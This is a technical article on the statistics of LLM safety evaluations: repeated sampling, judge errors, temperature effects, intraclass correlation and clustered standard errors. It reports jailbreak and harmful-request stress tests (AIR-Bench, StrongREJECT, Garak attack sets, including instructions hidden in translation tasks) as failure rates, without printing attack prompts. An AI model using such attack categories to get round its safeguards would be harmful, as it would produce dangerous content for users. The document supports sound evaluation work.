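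These refusals are a mild case, since they leave the person without an answer but aren't safety failures. They still show how an average can hide uneven rates, because the refusal rate for Zulu prompts was 4.5 times the average. *HealMed* also measured safety more directly, using an automated judge to score ten models' answers from 1 to 5 for safety. In Swahili, 16.6% of the answers scored 2 or lower, as did 22.5% of those in Zulu.

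### Other experiments with repeated responses

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment as Broadwater's paper on accelerated stress testing. Both papers cover GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, with up to 100 responses per prompt. Both also report failure rates of 5.5%, 6.8% and 7.6% at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 in a preliminary test of Gemma. They should count as one piece of evidence, even though one describes about 90 prompts in the main comparison and the other about 225.

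The conference paper contains the most direct sign that a model can fail almost every time on certain prompts. In a test with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the worst of the four models failed in 31.9% of responses, yet roughly two thirds of its prompts produced no failure. If every prompt had carried the same risk, only about 32% would have produced none. The failures therefore came from the remaining third or so of the prompts, and the model must have failed on those almost every time. However, a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same response on every attempt, so three failures on a prompt are not much more informative than one.

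Both papers also argue that short tests understate how often models fail. Short tests do understate the number of failing prompts, but the AIR-Bench results show that they need not understate the pooled rate. In the stress-testing paper, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 in a test with three responses per prompt, but its average in the run with 100 responses was 0.876. That average is calculated from the 80.5% of responses that were safe (scoring 1), the 14.1% that failed to refuse clearly (0.5) and the 5.4% that were harmful (0). The prompts and temperature were the same, and an average score shouldn't depend on the number of responses. The gap is more than six standard errors, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

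Gemma's failure rate in that run was 19.5%, about 30 times the 0.63% in the later AIR-Bench study. The earlier experiment used a small sample of AIR-Bench prompts balanced across 18 risk categories, but neither paper explains the difference. The comparison between the short and long AIR-Bench runs is therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because both runs used the same prompts and settings.

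Larsen's independent experiment supports the main finding. It collected 20 responses to each of 876 prompts from each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts received the same label all 20 times. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79% of the time. If every prompt had shared that probability, only about 1% of prompts would have received the same label all 20 times, but 73% did.

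### Errors by the judge

Some of this unevenness may come from the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that more responses to a prompt give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each acceptable response, a prompt whose responses are all acceptable has a 39.5% chance of at least one flag in 50 responses and a 78% chance in 150.

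The false-alarm rate in the AIR-Bench study can't have been a constant 1%, because 73% of Qwen's prompts had no flagged responses out of 150. But a much lower rate could account for the failures that appeared only in the long run. Even if none of the prompts that passed the short run had real failures, a false-alarm rate of 0.12% would be enough to flag 790 of them for Qwen, and 0.026% would flag 214 for Gemma. Broadwater and Broadwater's human check covered 200 responses, far too few to detect errors that rare.

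The evidence for many low-risk prompts is therefore weaker than it appears from the counts, particularly for Gemma. The prediction result strengthens it somewhat, because purely random false alarms would not depend on prompt content.

Systematic errors are harder to rule out. In the human check, the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered acceptable. The true false-alarm rate must be far lower, because flagged responses made up a much larger share of the check than of the full runs. All 17 had the label for responses that do not clearly refuse. In the stress-testing study, Broadwater instructed the judge to apply this label to any response without an explicit refusal of a harmful request, even if the response was safe and ethical.

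If a model reliably answers some type of prompt by changing the subject, such a judge may wrongly flag the response every time. Those prompts would look almost certain to produce failures, similar prompts would look risky too, and a statistical model trained on the labels would learn to predict the judge's mistakes. To check for this, people would have to label several responses to each of the prompts that appear riskiest.

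The choice of judge can also change how many prompts appear to fail. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 100 times each. When they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, every request succeeded at least once. The share of requests with at least one success was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. The researchers also read the responses themselves and informally estimated the share at about 42%.

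None of these figures is evidence that risk is uneven. If all 50 requests had the same 0.7% risk of failure per attempt, about half of them would still fail at least once in 100 attempts each.

Larsen found smaller effects from judge error. Switching judges lowered the share of Llama's prompts with inconsistent labels from 32% to 27%. For Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, labels varied on 81 prompts, and the judge alone caused the variation on at least nine of them.

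### Temperature

Broadwater and Broadwater collected their AIR-Bench responses at a temperature of 0.2, which probably made prompt risk more uneven than a higher temperature would have. At each step, a temperature of T raises the probability of every candidate piece of text to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.2 the power is 5, which concentrates probability on the likeliest pieces and leaves almost none for unlikely ones.

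As a simplified case, suppose that the first piece of text a model samples decides whether it refuses or complies. A prompt with a 10% chance of compliance at temperature 1 would have about a 0.002% chance at temperature 0.2, while a prompt with a 60% chance would rise to 88%. Lowering the temperature pushes risks towards 0 or 1, depending on which side of 50% they start. This is only a rough guide, because real responses involve hundreds of such draws. The AIR-Bench responses still varied in wording. Only 181 of the 28,470 Qwen responses in the short run exactly matched their counterparts in the long run.

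Larsen found, as expected, that labels varied more among responses to the same prompt at higher temperature. Among five responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 4.9% to 12.6%.

The pooled rate may not reflect this change at all. In the stress-testing study, three of the four models had fairly stable failure rates between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3%. An evaluator who tests at a low temperature could therefore report roughly the right average for a product that runs at a higher one, but be wrong about how many prompts sometimes fail.

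### Small models and safer ones

Almost all the models in these repeated-response experiments have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and the one larger model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Frontier models refuse harmful requests more reliably, and the experiments do not show directly whether their remaining failures are spread across many prompts or concentrated on a few.

A smaller test by Broadwater and Broadwater gives some indication of what can happen when a model becomes safer. They sent Qwen the 313 harmful requests in a benchmark called StrongREJECT, 25 times each, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) that told it to refuse harmful requests:

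| | Without the safety instruction | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 7,825 responses | 485 | 46 |
| Pooled failure rate | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 57 | 6 |
| Average failures in 25 responses, on those prompts | 8.5 | 7.7 |

The instruction cut the pooled rate to about a tenth of its earlier value. Most of the prompts that had failed before produced no failures in 25 responses each, but the model still failed about 31% of the time on the remaining six. Six prompts are too few to support a general rule, and under StrongREJECT's own scoring method, 16 prompts still failed with the instruction. But if frontier models have improved in the same way, their lower pooled rates may come from having fewer failing prompts, while the risk on each of those prompts remains high.

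## What makes prompts a cluster

The usual error formulas remain valid even when prompts differ greatly in risk, as long as the evaluator draws each prompt independently and collects one response to each. Drawing prompts in groups makes the outcomes dependent. An evaluator who picks a topic and then writes ten prompts about it has made one choice that affects ten outcomes. If the model tends to fail on that topic, it is likely to fail on all ten prompts.

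Clustering therefore depends on how the evaluator collected the sample as well as on the model. Suppose one topic in a hundred on a very long list behaves like the failing topic in the running example. If an evaluator drew 1,000 prompts independently from the whole list and collected five responses to each, the standard error of the pooled rate, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, would be about 0.30 percentage points. Drawing 100 topics and then ten prompts from each would raise the standard error to 0.96 points, with the same model, list and number of responses.

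### From responses to languages

The smallest cluster is the set of responses to one prompt. Larsen found that a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, and that this rate ranged from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. A second response to the same prompt therefore usually adds less information about the pooled rate than a response to a new prompt.

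Several prompts can also express one intent in different words. Outcomes for such rewordings are related but far from identical. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse and found that some models refused one wording but answered another with the same meaning. These contradictions were widespread in some cases and limited to particular areas of meaning in others.

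Evaluators often produce many prompts from one template. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of 5,000 school maths problems, consists of 100 templates with 50 versions of each, which differ in their names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) points out that results from the same template are not independent. A topic is a broader grouping that may include many templates and intents.

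Languages don't fit neatly into this hierarchy. If an evaluator translates every prompt into ten languages, each response belongs to both a topic and a language, and neither contains the other. Statisticians call such groupings crossed. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, has separate terms for each pairing of model, benchmark and language.

Translating a prompt can also change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether individual questions are harder or easier in another language than in English, beyond any general difference between the languages. On average, difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3% of the questions tested in MGSM, a maths benchmark, and 31.8% of those in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

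### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two outcomes from the same cluster are. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. A single outcome then has a variance of R(1 − R), where R is the pooled failure rate. If an evaluator picks a cluster at random and draws two responses from it, the covariance between them equals the variance of risk across clusters. So

ρ = (variance of cluster risk) / (R(1 − R)).

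If two equally common topics have risks of 10% and 30%, R is 20%. Each topic's risk is 10 percentage points from R, so the variance of risk is 0.1² = 0.01. Dividing this by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gives ρ = 0.0625, a low correlation even though one topic is three times as risky as the other.

There is a more intuitive way to read ρ. Once one response in a cluster has failed, the chance that another response from it fails is

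R + ρ(1 − R).

In the small example that is 25%, compared with 20% for a response from a randomly chosen topic.

With each prompt as a cluster, model A from the earlier comparison has a ρ of 0 and model B has a ρ of 1. Models C and D both have a ρ of about 0.5, although D has prompts that always fail and C has none. The correlation depends only on the average and variance of risk, so it doesn't determine how often the worst prompts fail.

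In the running example, the correlation ρ between two responses on the same topic is 0.92. If one response fails, the chance that another response on that topic fails rises from 1% to 92%. The correlation is also 0.92 for two responses to the same prompt, so they are no more alike than responses to different prompts on the same topic. Topics therefore account for nearly all the clustering.

### A whole list of topics or a sample

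To compute a standard error for the 1.0% rate, the evaluator has to decide whether the 100 topics are all the topics the claim covers or a sample from a larger set.

The variance of an outcome in the running example is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Of this, 0.00912 comes from differences between topics and 0.00078 from variation within them. (The first part divided by the total is the ρ of 0.92.) The standard error is the square root of the figure in the middle column below:

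| Treatment of the topics | Variance of the estimated rate | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 topics are the whole list | 0.00078 / 5,000 | 0.04 |
| Clustering ignored | 0.0099 / 5,000 | 0.14 |
| The 100 topics are a sample | 0.00912 / 100 + 0.00078 / 5,000 | 0.96 |

If the topics are the whole list, anyone repeating the evaluation would test the same 100 topics, including the failing one, so the result would vary only because responses vary within each topic. If the topics are a sample, a second evaluator would draw 100 others, perhaps with no failing topic or with two. Differences between topics then average out over only 100 draws, however many responses the evaluator collects on each topic.

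The figure of 0.04 leaves out differences between prompts within a topic, but accounting for them gives the same value to two decimal places. It is probably a little low because the 97 topics without failures add nothing to the estimated variance.

Ignoring clustering would be correct if the 5,000 prompts had been drawn independently, with one response to each. In this evaluation, it overstates the uncertainty if the topics are a fixed list and greatly understates it if they are a sample. The developer's threshold of 2% is 1 point above the observed rate, which is about 25 standard errors for a fixed list, seven if clustering is ignored, and one for a sample of topics. The 50 failures therefore strongly support the claim if the topics are fixed, but barely support it if they are a sample.

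The distinction that NIST draws between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy across similar questions is the same choice, applied to questions instead of topics. NIST illustrates it with results from 22 frontier models. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark itself but not in accuracy across the wider population. NIST also finds that the simplest standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number, is too wide for the fixed benchmark but valid for the wider population. (NIST's preferred tool for the wider population is a mixed model, a kind of hierarchical model.)

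A fixed list makes sense when someone has defined it independently of the test. For example, a developer could claim a low failure rate across the categories of harm in its usage policy, and test all of them. But most safety claims extend beyond the tested categories. If an evaluator chose 100 topics as examples of what people might ask about, the claim also covers topics that the test left out, so 0.96 is the more appropriate figure.

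Even 0.96 is valid only if the evaluator drew the topics at random, which evaluators seldom do. If they chose topics they thought were dangerous, the measured failure rate is probably too high for the wider set of topics. If they chose topics that developers already train models to refuse, it is probably too low. A larger standard error doesn't correct either bias.

### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists faced the same problem with words. Suppose a researcher times 50 people as they recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they recognise the nouns faster. If the statistical test treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, a significant result supports a claim only about those 40 words. The researcher usually wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the difference. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this error the "language-as-fixed-effect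 fallacy" in 1973.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments that sampled both people and words. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that treated both as samples were very conservative when the words differed little.

Długosz and colleagues found the fallacy in research on language models. The original GSM-Symbolic study reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the 5,000 new problems than on the 100 problems behind the templates, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with an analysis that let each template have its own difficulty, and measured uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single problems. Only eight models showed a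 significant change, even before correcting for testing 20 models at once.

The other 12 models may still have got worse, since a real drop can fail to reach significance with only 100 templates. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Controlling for this removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases.

### When to adjust for clustering

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why economists adjust for some groupings, such as states, but not for others, such as gender, when people of the same gender may also have similar outcomes. Their question challenges the view that it is safest to always allow for clusters. Many economists have taken that view, and Clark's argument might suggest that evaluators should too.

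According to Abadie and colleagues, correlation within groups does not decide whether to adjust standard errors for clustering. They show that a simple average needs no adjustment when a researcher samples individuals at random from the whole population, even if outcomes within groups are strongly correlated. Adjusting anyway makes the confidence intervals too wide, possibly by a lot. In their example of college attendance and earnings, which uses census data on 2.6 million Americans, the ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the one adjusted for clustering by state was 0.0269. Their recommended method, which accounts for the data including every state, gave 0.0035.

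In a 2017 draft of the paper, Abadie and colleagues say the reason to adjust standard errors for clustering is that the population contains clusters that the sample does not. The data can show how much clusters differ, but not whether any are missing. To determine that, an analyst needs to know how the evaluator chose the topics and which topics the claim covers.

The choice is not all or nothing. If the sample includes a share q of the clusters in the population, Abadie and colleagues combine two variances, giving a weight of q to the variance for a complete list and 1 − q to the variance for a small sample from a large set. They derive this for estimates of a treatment's effect, but the same weighting holds for a plain average. Applied to the running example, it gives:

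| Share of the relevant topics that the evaluator tested | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| Close to 0% | 0.96 |

Even with 90% of the topics tested, the standard error is about eight times as large as for a complete list, because one untested topic could be as bad as the failing one. To use this method, an evaluator must know the total number of topics, which is easy to find for a policy with numbered categories but impossible to find for the questions users might raise next year.

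### Inferring clusters from text

So far the evaluator has known which prompts belong together, but many benchmarks have no labels for these groups, or only broad ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) proposes a method that infers the clusters from the text of the prompts.

They first checked whether prompts in common benchmarks form groups. They converted each prompt into an embedding and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances from randomly chosen prompts to their nearest neighbours with the distances from random points in the same space to the nearest prompt. The statistic is the sum of the second set of distances divided by the sum of both sets. It is about 0.5 when prompts are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they are tightly grouped.

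All 15 benchmarks and subsets scored above 0.6, from 0.609 for HarmBench's copyright prompts to 0.896 for MMLU's world history questions. These scores are weaker evidence of clustering than they look, because real sentences occupy only a small part of an embedding space, so almost any collection of them would probably score above 0.5. The statistic also uses only the text of the prompts, and a benchmark can have many similar prompts without correlated failures.

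The method itself does use the outcomes. It repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Merge the prompts with the most similar embeddings, and then the most similar groups, until S clusters remain.
3. Give each cluster a single risk that all its prompts share. Before the data, every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After x failures in M responses, the risk has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + M − x.
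4. Average the risks of the S clusters, giving each cluster the same weight.

The final estimate gives more weight to the draws that make the observed outcomes more probable. The text determines which prompts merge first, and the outcomes help determine how far the merging goes.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried the method on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, using four sets of attacks from the security scanner Garak. Each set has between 36 and 64 prompts, and each model responded to every prompt 25 times. They found that the usual analysis overcounts independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, which is the number of prompts divided by the number of inferred clusters. The prior alone implies a factor of about two, so only the higher values are clear evidence from the outcomes that the prompts cluster. They report that their estimates were sensitive only to strongly informative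 priors.

### Similar text, different risk

The method assumes that prompts with similar text have the same risk. The contradictory refusals that Anonto and colleagues found are a direct reason to doubt this, because a harmless change of wording can change the outcome. Prompts that look unrelated may also fail for the same reason, for instance because they all use a language in which the model had little safety training.

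Text similarity seems to be a useful guide to shared risk for some attacks but a poor one for others. In the tests, the method reduced the error in predicting Mamba's held-out results by 73%, compared with an analysis without clusters, on prompts that request control codes for a computer terminal, but by only about 4% on prompts that hide an instruction inside a translation task. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting risk vary within clusters as a future extension.

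### What equal weights estimate

Giving every cluster the same weight also changes what the method estimates. Suppose a model never fails on 90 prompts about homework and fails half the time on ten about weapons. The pooled failure rate is 5%, but the average of the two cluster rates is 25%. Which figure is better depends on why the clusters differ in size. If someone happened to write many versions of one attack, the size of that cluster doesn't reflect how common such requests are, and equal weights are reasonable. If the evaluator sampled prompts in proportion to use, the sizes do reflect how common each kind of request is, and equal weights discard that information.

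The difference affected the comparison between the two models. On the terminal-code prompts, attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With the clusters weighted equally, the rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the gap disappeared.

For Mamba, the reported interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%. Treating clusters as a sample would normally widen an interval. This one is narrow because the method averages only over the clusters in the test set and ignores the possibility that another test set would contain different ones.

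The prior in the third step causes a further problem when failures are rare. If the method recovered exactly the 100 topics of the running example, each topic with no failures in 50 responses would get an estimated risk of 1/52, or 1.9%. The estimated average over all topics would be 2.9%, compared with an observed rate of 1.0%. The developer's claim of a rate below 2% would then fail mainly because of the prior. Even if the model had no failures on any topic, the estimate would be 1.9%, only just below the threshold.

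## Clustered standard errors for a failure rate

The clustered standard error estimates how much the pooled failure rate depends on which topics the evaluator happened to draw. Computing it requires only a cluster label for each response, with no assumption about how risk varies between topics.

### From residuals to a standard error

A failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and r is the observed failure rate over n responses. The residual of a response is its outcome minus r. If r is 1%, each failure has a residual of 0.99 and each pass −0.01.

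The derivation takes three steps:

1. The error in r is the sum of every response's deviation from the true rate R, divided by n.
2. Add up the deviations within each cluster. They may be correlated in any way, but if the evaluator drew the clusters independently, the totals for different clusters are independent. The variance of the whole sum is then the sum of the variances of these totals.
3. Each total has an expected value of zero, so its square estimates its variance. R is unknown, so the residuals stand in for the deviations.

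For G clusters whose residuals add up to S_1, S_2, …, S_G, this gives

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(S_1² + S_2² + … + S_G²).

In a cluster of m responses with k failures, S equals k − mr, the number of failures minus the number expected at the average rate r. A cluster therefore adds almost nothing to the standard error if it fails at about the average rate, and a great deal if it fails far more often.

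Expanding the squares in the formula gives the ordinary variance plus a correction. The ordinary variance comes from the squared residuals, and the correction comes from the products of different residuals in the same cluster. If outcomes within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and the clustered and ordinary standard errors are about equal. If every cluster passes or fails as a whole, the formula treats each cluster as a single observation.

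Social scientists developed the method, and in 2024 Miller argued for using it in language-model evaluation. Miller writes the formula as the ordinary variance plus the products of deviations within each cluster, and derives it from a regression that estimates only the average. Anthropic, where Miller worked, summarised the advice in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the evaluators drew at random. In a reading test, that unit is the passage rather than the question.

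### The design effect

When all clusters have m responses, the effect of clustering depends on only two numbers. Let v be the variance of one outcome, R(1 − R), and ρ the intraclass correlation. The total of m outcomes has m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, so its variance is

mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent outcomes would give mv. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles it. If clusters differ in size, using the average size gives a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

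Miller measured the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, from which one can work out a rough correlation:

| Benchmark | Cluster | Questions per cluster | Ratio of standard errors | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | Passage | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths) | One problem in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
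| RACE-H (reading) | Passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

These results date from 2024 and concern correct answers, not safety failures. More recent measurements cover an even wider range. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this clustering raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest comparisons between leading models was significant once the analysis treated each rule as one observation.

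*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.26, but with 20 answers per prompt, it reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt made no measurable difference to votes on Arena, where people compare answers from two models and hardly any prompts appear more than once.

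If two models answered the same prompts, the analyst can compare them by subtracting one model's outcome from the other's on each prompt and applying the clustered formula to the differences. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the variation between prompts cancels out. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. Applying the design effect for a single model's rate to the comparison could make the margin of error too wide.

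### Why extra responses soon stop helping

An evaluator who wants a smaller standard error can collect more responses to each prompt or add more prompts. Miller separates the variance into two parts to show what each choice achieves. For M independently drawn prompts with m responses each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(1/M) × (variance of prompt risk + average of p(1 − p) / m).

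The first term in the brackets comes from differences between prompts, and the second from chance variation among responses to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second.

In Miller's example, the prompts' failure risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Compared with one response per prompt, two responses cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

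The AIR-Bench results for Qwen 2.5 7B show how quickly the benefit can run out. Broadwater and Broadwater do not report an intraclass correlation, but a rough value follows from their counts. A Beta distribution of prompt risk with an average of 7.5% and a correlation of 0.63 predicts about 770 prompts with at least one failure in five responses, and they observed 771. (For 150 responses it predicts about 1,450, somewhat below the observed 1,554.) The table below is calculated from that correlation and treats the prompts as independent draws:

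| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Effective sample size | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,694 | 5,694 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 11,388 | 6,990 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 28,470 | 8,090 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 854,100 | 9,000 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 9,040 | 0.28 |

With 150 responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.63, or about 95, so 854,100 responses carry about as much information on the pooled rate as 9,000 independent ones. The ordinary formula would give a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, a tenth of the correct value. The long run used 30 times as many responses as the short one, but its effective sample size was only 11% larger.

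The figure of 9,000 depends on the assumed Beta distribution. Without that assumption, the short run's counts are compatible with correlations from 0.41 to 0.78, and so with effective sample sizes from about 13,600 down to 7,300. The true effective sample size could be lower still if AIR-Bench's 314 intents are a sample from a longer list, because prompts with the same intent probably have related risks. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that the confidence intervals in their own ranking experiment ignore this dependence.

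The long run was still useful, since its purpose was to find prompts that fail rarely. The same data can have different effective sample sizes for different questions. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 clustered rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between responses. A lower temperature pushes each prompt's risk towards 0 or 1, which turns variation within prompts into variation between them. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and responses are one word long, going from temperature 1 to 0 triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same prompts can't reduce that variance. The average risk can also change. For risks spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%.

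*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models on calling software tools, found that for models already running at temperature 0, repeated runs added almost nothing after a small initial check. It recommends using the computing budget for reworded prompts, grader checks, or a wider range of tasks instead.

### The error in the running example

The running example has 100 topics with 50 responses each and a pooled failure rate of 1%, so the expected number of failures per topic is 0.5. The sums of residuals are:

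| Topics | Failures in each | Sum of residuals in each | Squares, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failing topic | 48 | 47.5 | 2,256.25 |
| Two topics with one failure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other 97 topics | 0 | −0.5 | 24.25 |
| All 100 topics | | | 2,281 |

The square root of 2,281 is 47.8. Dividing this by 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.96 percentage points, which matches the one found earlier for a sample of topics. Ignoring clustering gives 0.14 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.92, or about 46, so the 5,000 responses estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 109 independent ones would.

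The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the observed rate plus 1.645 clustered standard errors, or about 2.6%. The naive bound of 1.3% supported the developer's claim that the rate is below 2%, but the clustered bound, calculated from the same data, does not.

The evaluator would need more topics to support the claim. If the failure rate and the variation between topics stayed the same, about 250 topics would lower the upper bound to 2%. Collecting more responses on the same topics would not be enough, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error by less than a thousandth of a point.

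The choice of cluster also determines whether the claim passes. Clustering by prompt instead of by topic gives a standard error of only 0.30 points and an upper bound of 1.5%, so the claim passes. But that calculation accounts only for correlation among the five responses to each prompt and ignores correlation among the ten prompts in each topic. Topic is the right cluster because the evaluator drew topics first.

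Evaluation software makes this mistake easy. *Scoring Metrics*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents how the institute's open-source framework, Inspect, calculates standard errors. By default, Inspect averages repeated responses to each prompt and computes the standard error across prompts, which would give 0.30 in the running example. To get 0.96, the evaluator has to name the topic as the cluster in an optional setting. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends accuracy and a standard error as the minimum for pass-or-fail outcomes, so an evaluation can meet that minimum without accounting for topics.

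### Where the method fails

In the running example, the usual two-sided 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −0.9% to 2.9%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The interval is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations has an approximately normal, and therefore symmetric, distribution. With about 109 effective observations, the lower limit falls below zero for any observed rate under 3.4%, and the hoped-for rate in most safety evaluations is well below that.

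A lower confidence limit below zero is a sign that the normal approximation is poor. A safety claim uses only the upper limit, but that limit depends on the same approximation. The normal approximation is unreliable in three situations.

The theorem requires many clusters, no matter how many responses each contains. An evaluation in five languages has five clusters if the claim extends to other languages. The formula also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters, because the residuals are measured from an average fitted to the same data. With one cluster, the residuals add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

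When failures occur in only one or two clusters, those clusters can account for nearly all of the estimated variance. In the running example, the failing topic accounts for 99% of it (2,256 of 2,281), so the standard error depends almost entirely on how many such topics the evaluator happened to draw.

The true failure rate on the longer list described earlier is 1%. An evaluator who draws 100 topics from that list has a 37% chance of missing every failing topic and reporting a rate of about 0.04%. The clustered upper bound would then be about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the true rate. The bound should lie above the true rate in 95% of evaluations, but it would do so in only about 63%.

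As a result, unsafe models can pass. If 2.1% of the topics on the list were failing topics, the true rate would be just above 2%, but the evaluator would still draw no failing topics 12% of the time and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 2%. A valid test would make this error at most 5% of the time.

If an evaluator observes no failures, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one, so the upper bound is 0% whether the evaluator tested 1,000 topics or two.

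### A simulation of small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often different types of interval contain a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 values for the true accuracy and, for each value, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in total. They then compared how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy with its confidence level, for levels from 80% to 99.5%.

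In the clustered version, each cluster's accuracy is drawn from a Beta distribution centred on the model's overall accuracy. A second random number, d, controls how much the clusters differ. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), with a median of about 0.59, so correlation within the simulated clusters is typically about as strong as in the Qwen results. The paper does not report how many clusters the questions formed, so it is hard to tell how many a real evaluation would need to be safe.

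In small samples, neither clustered nor ordinary standard errors produced intervals with the right coverage. Neither did the bootstrap, which resamples the data, or the standard binomial methods, which ignore clusters. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster kept its stated coverage at every sample size. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

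The Bayesian model had an advantage in the main test because it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data, which gives a Bayesian interval the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies drawn from other distributions, or fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, and the clustered Bayesian model still came close to its stated coverage. But a fixed accuracy of 95% means a failure rate of 5%, several times the rates in most safety claims. The simulation is good evidence against relying on clustered standard errors in small samples, but weaker evidence that this particular Bayesian model works when failures are rare.

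### Corrections and exact bounds

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind, but some partial remedies exist. An evaluator willing to discard information can also compute a simple exact bound.

With G clusters, the most common correction multiplies the estimated variance by G/(G − 1) and replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution on G − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. For five clusters, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound rises from 1.645 to 2.13. Inspect uses this t distribution for its confidence intervals. Because the running example has 100 clusters, the correction only moves the upper bound from 2.57% to 2.59%, even though a single topic produced nearly all the failures.

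The textbook chapter *Clustered and Robust Inference* covers the wild cluster bootstrap, a more elaborate remedy for having few clusters. This method creates artificial data sets by randomly flipping the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, then uses them to judge how unusual the observed result is. Neither this method nor the t distribution helps when there are no failures, because the residuals and standard errors are then zero.

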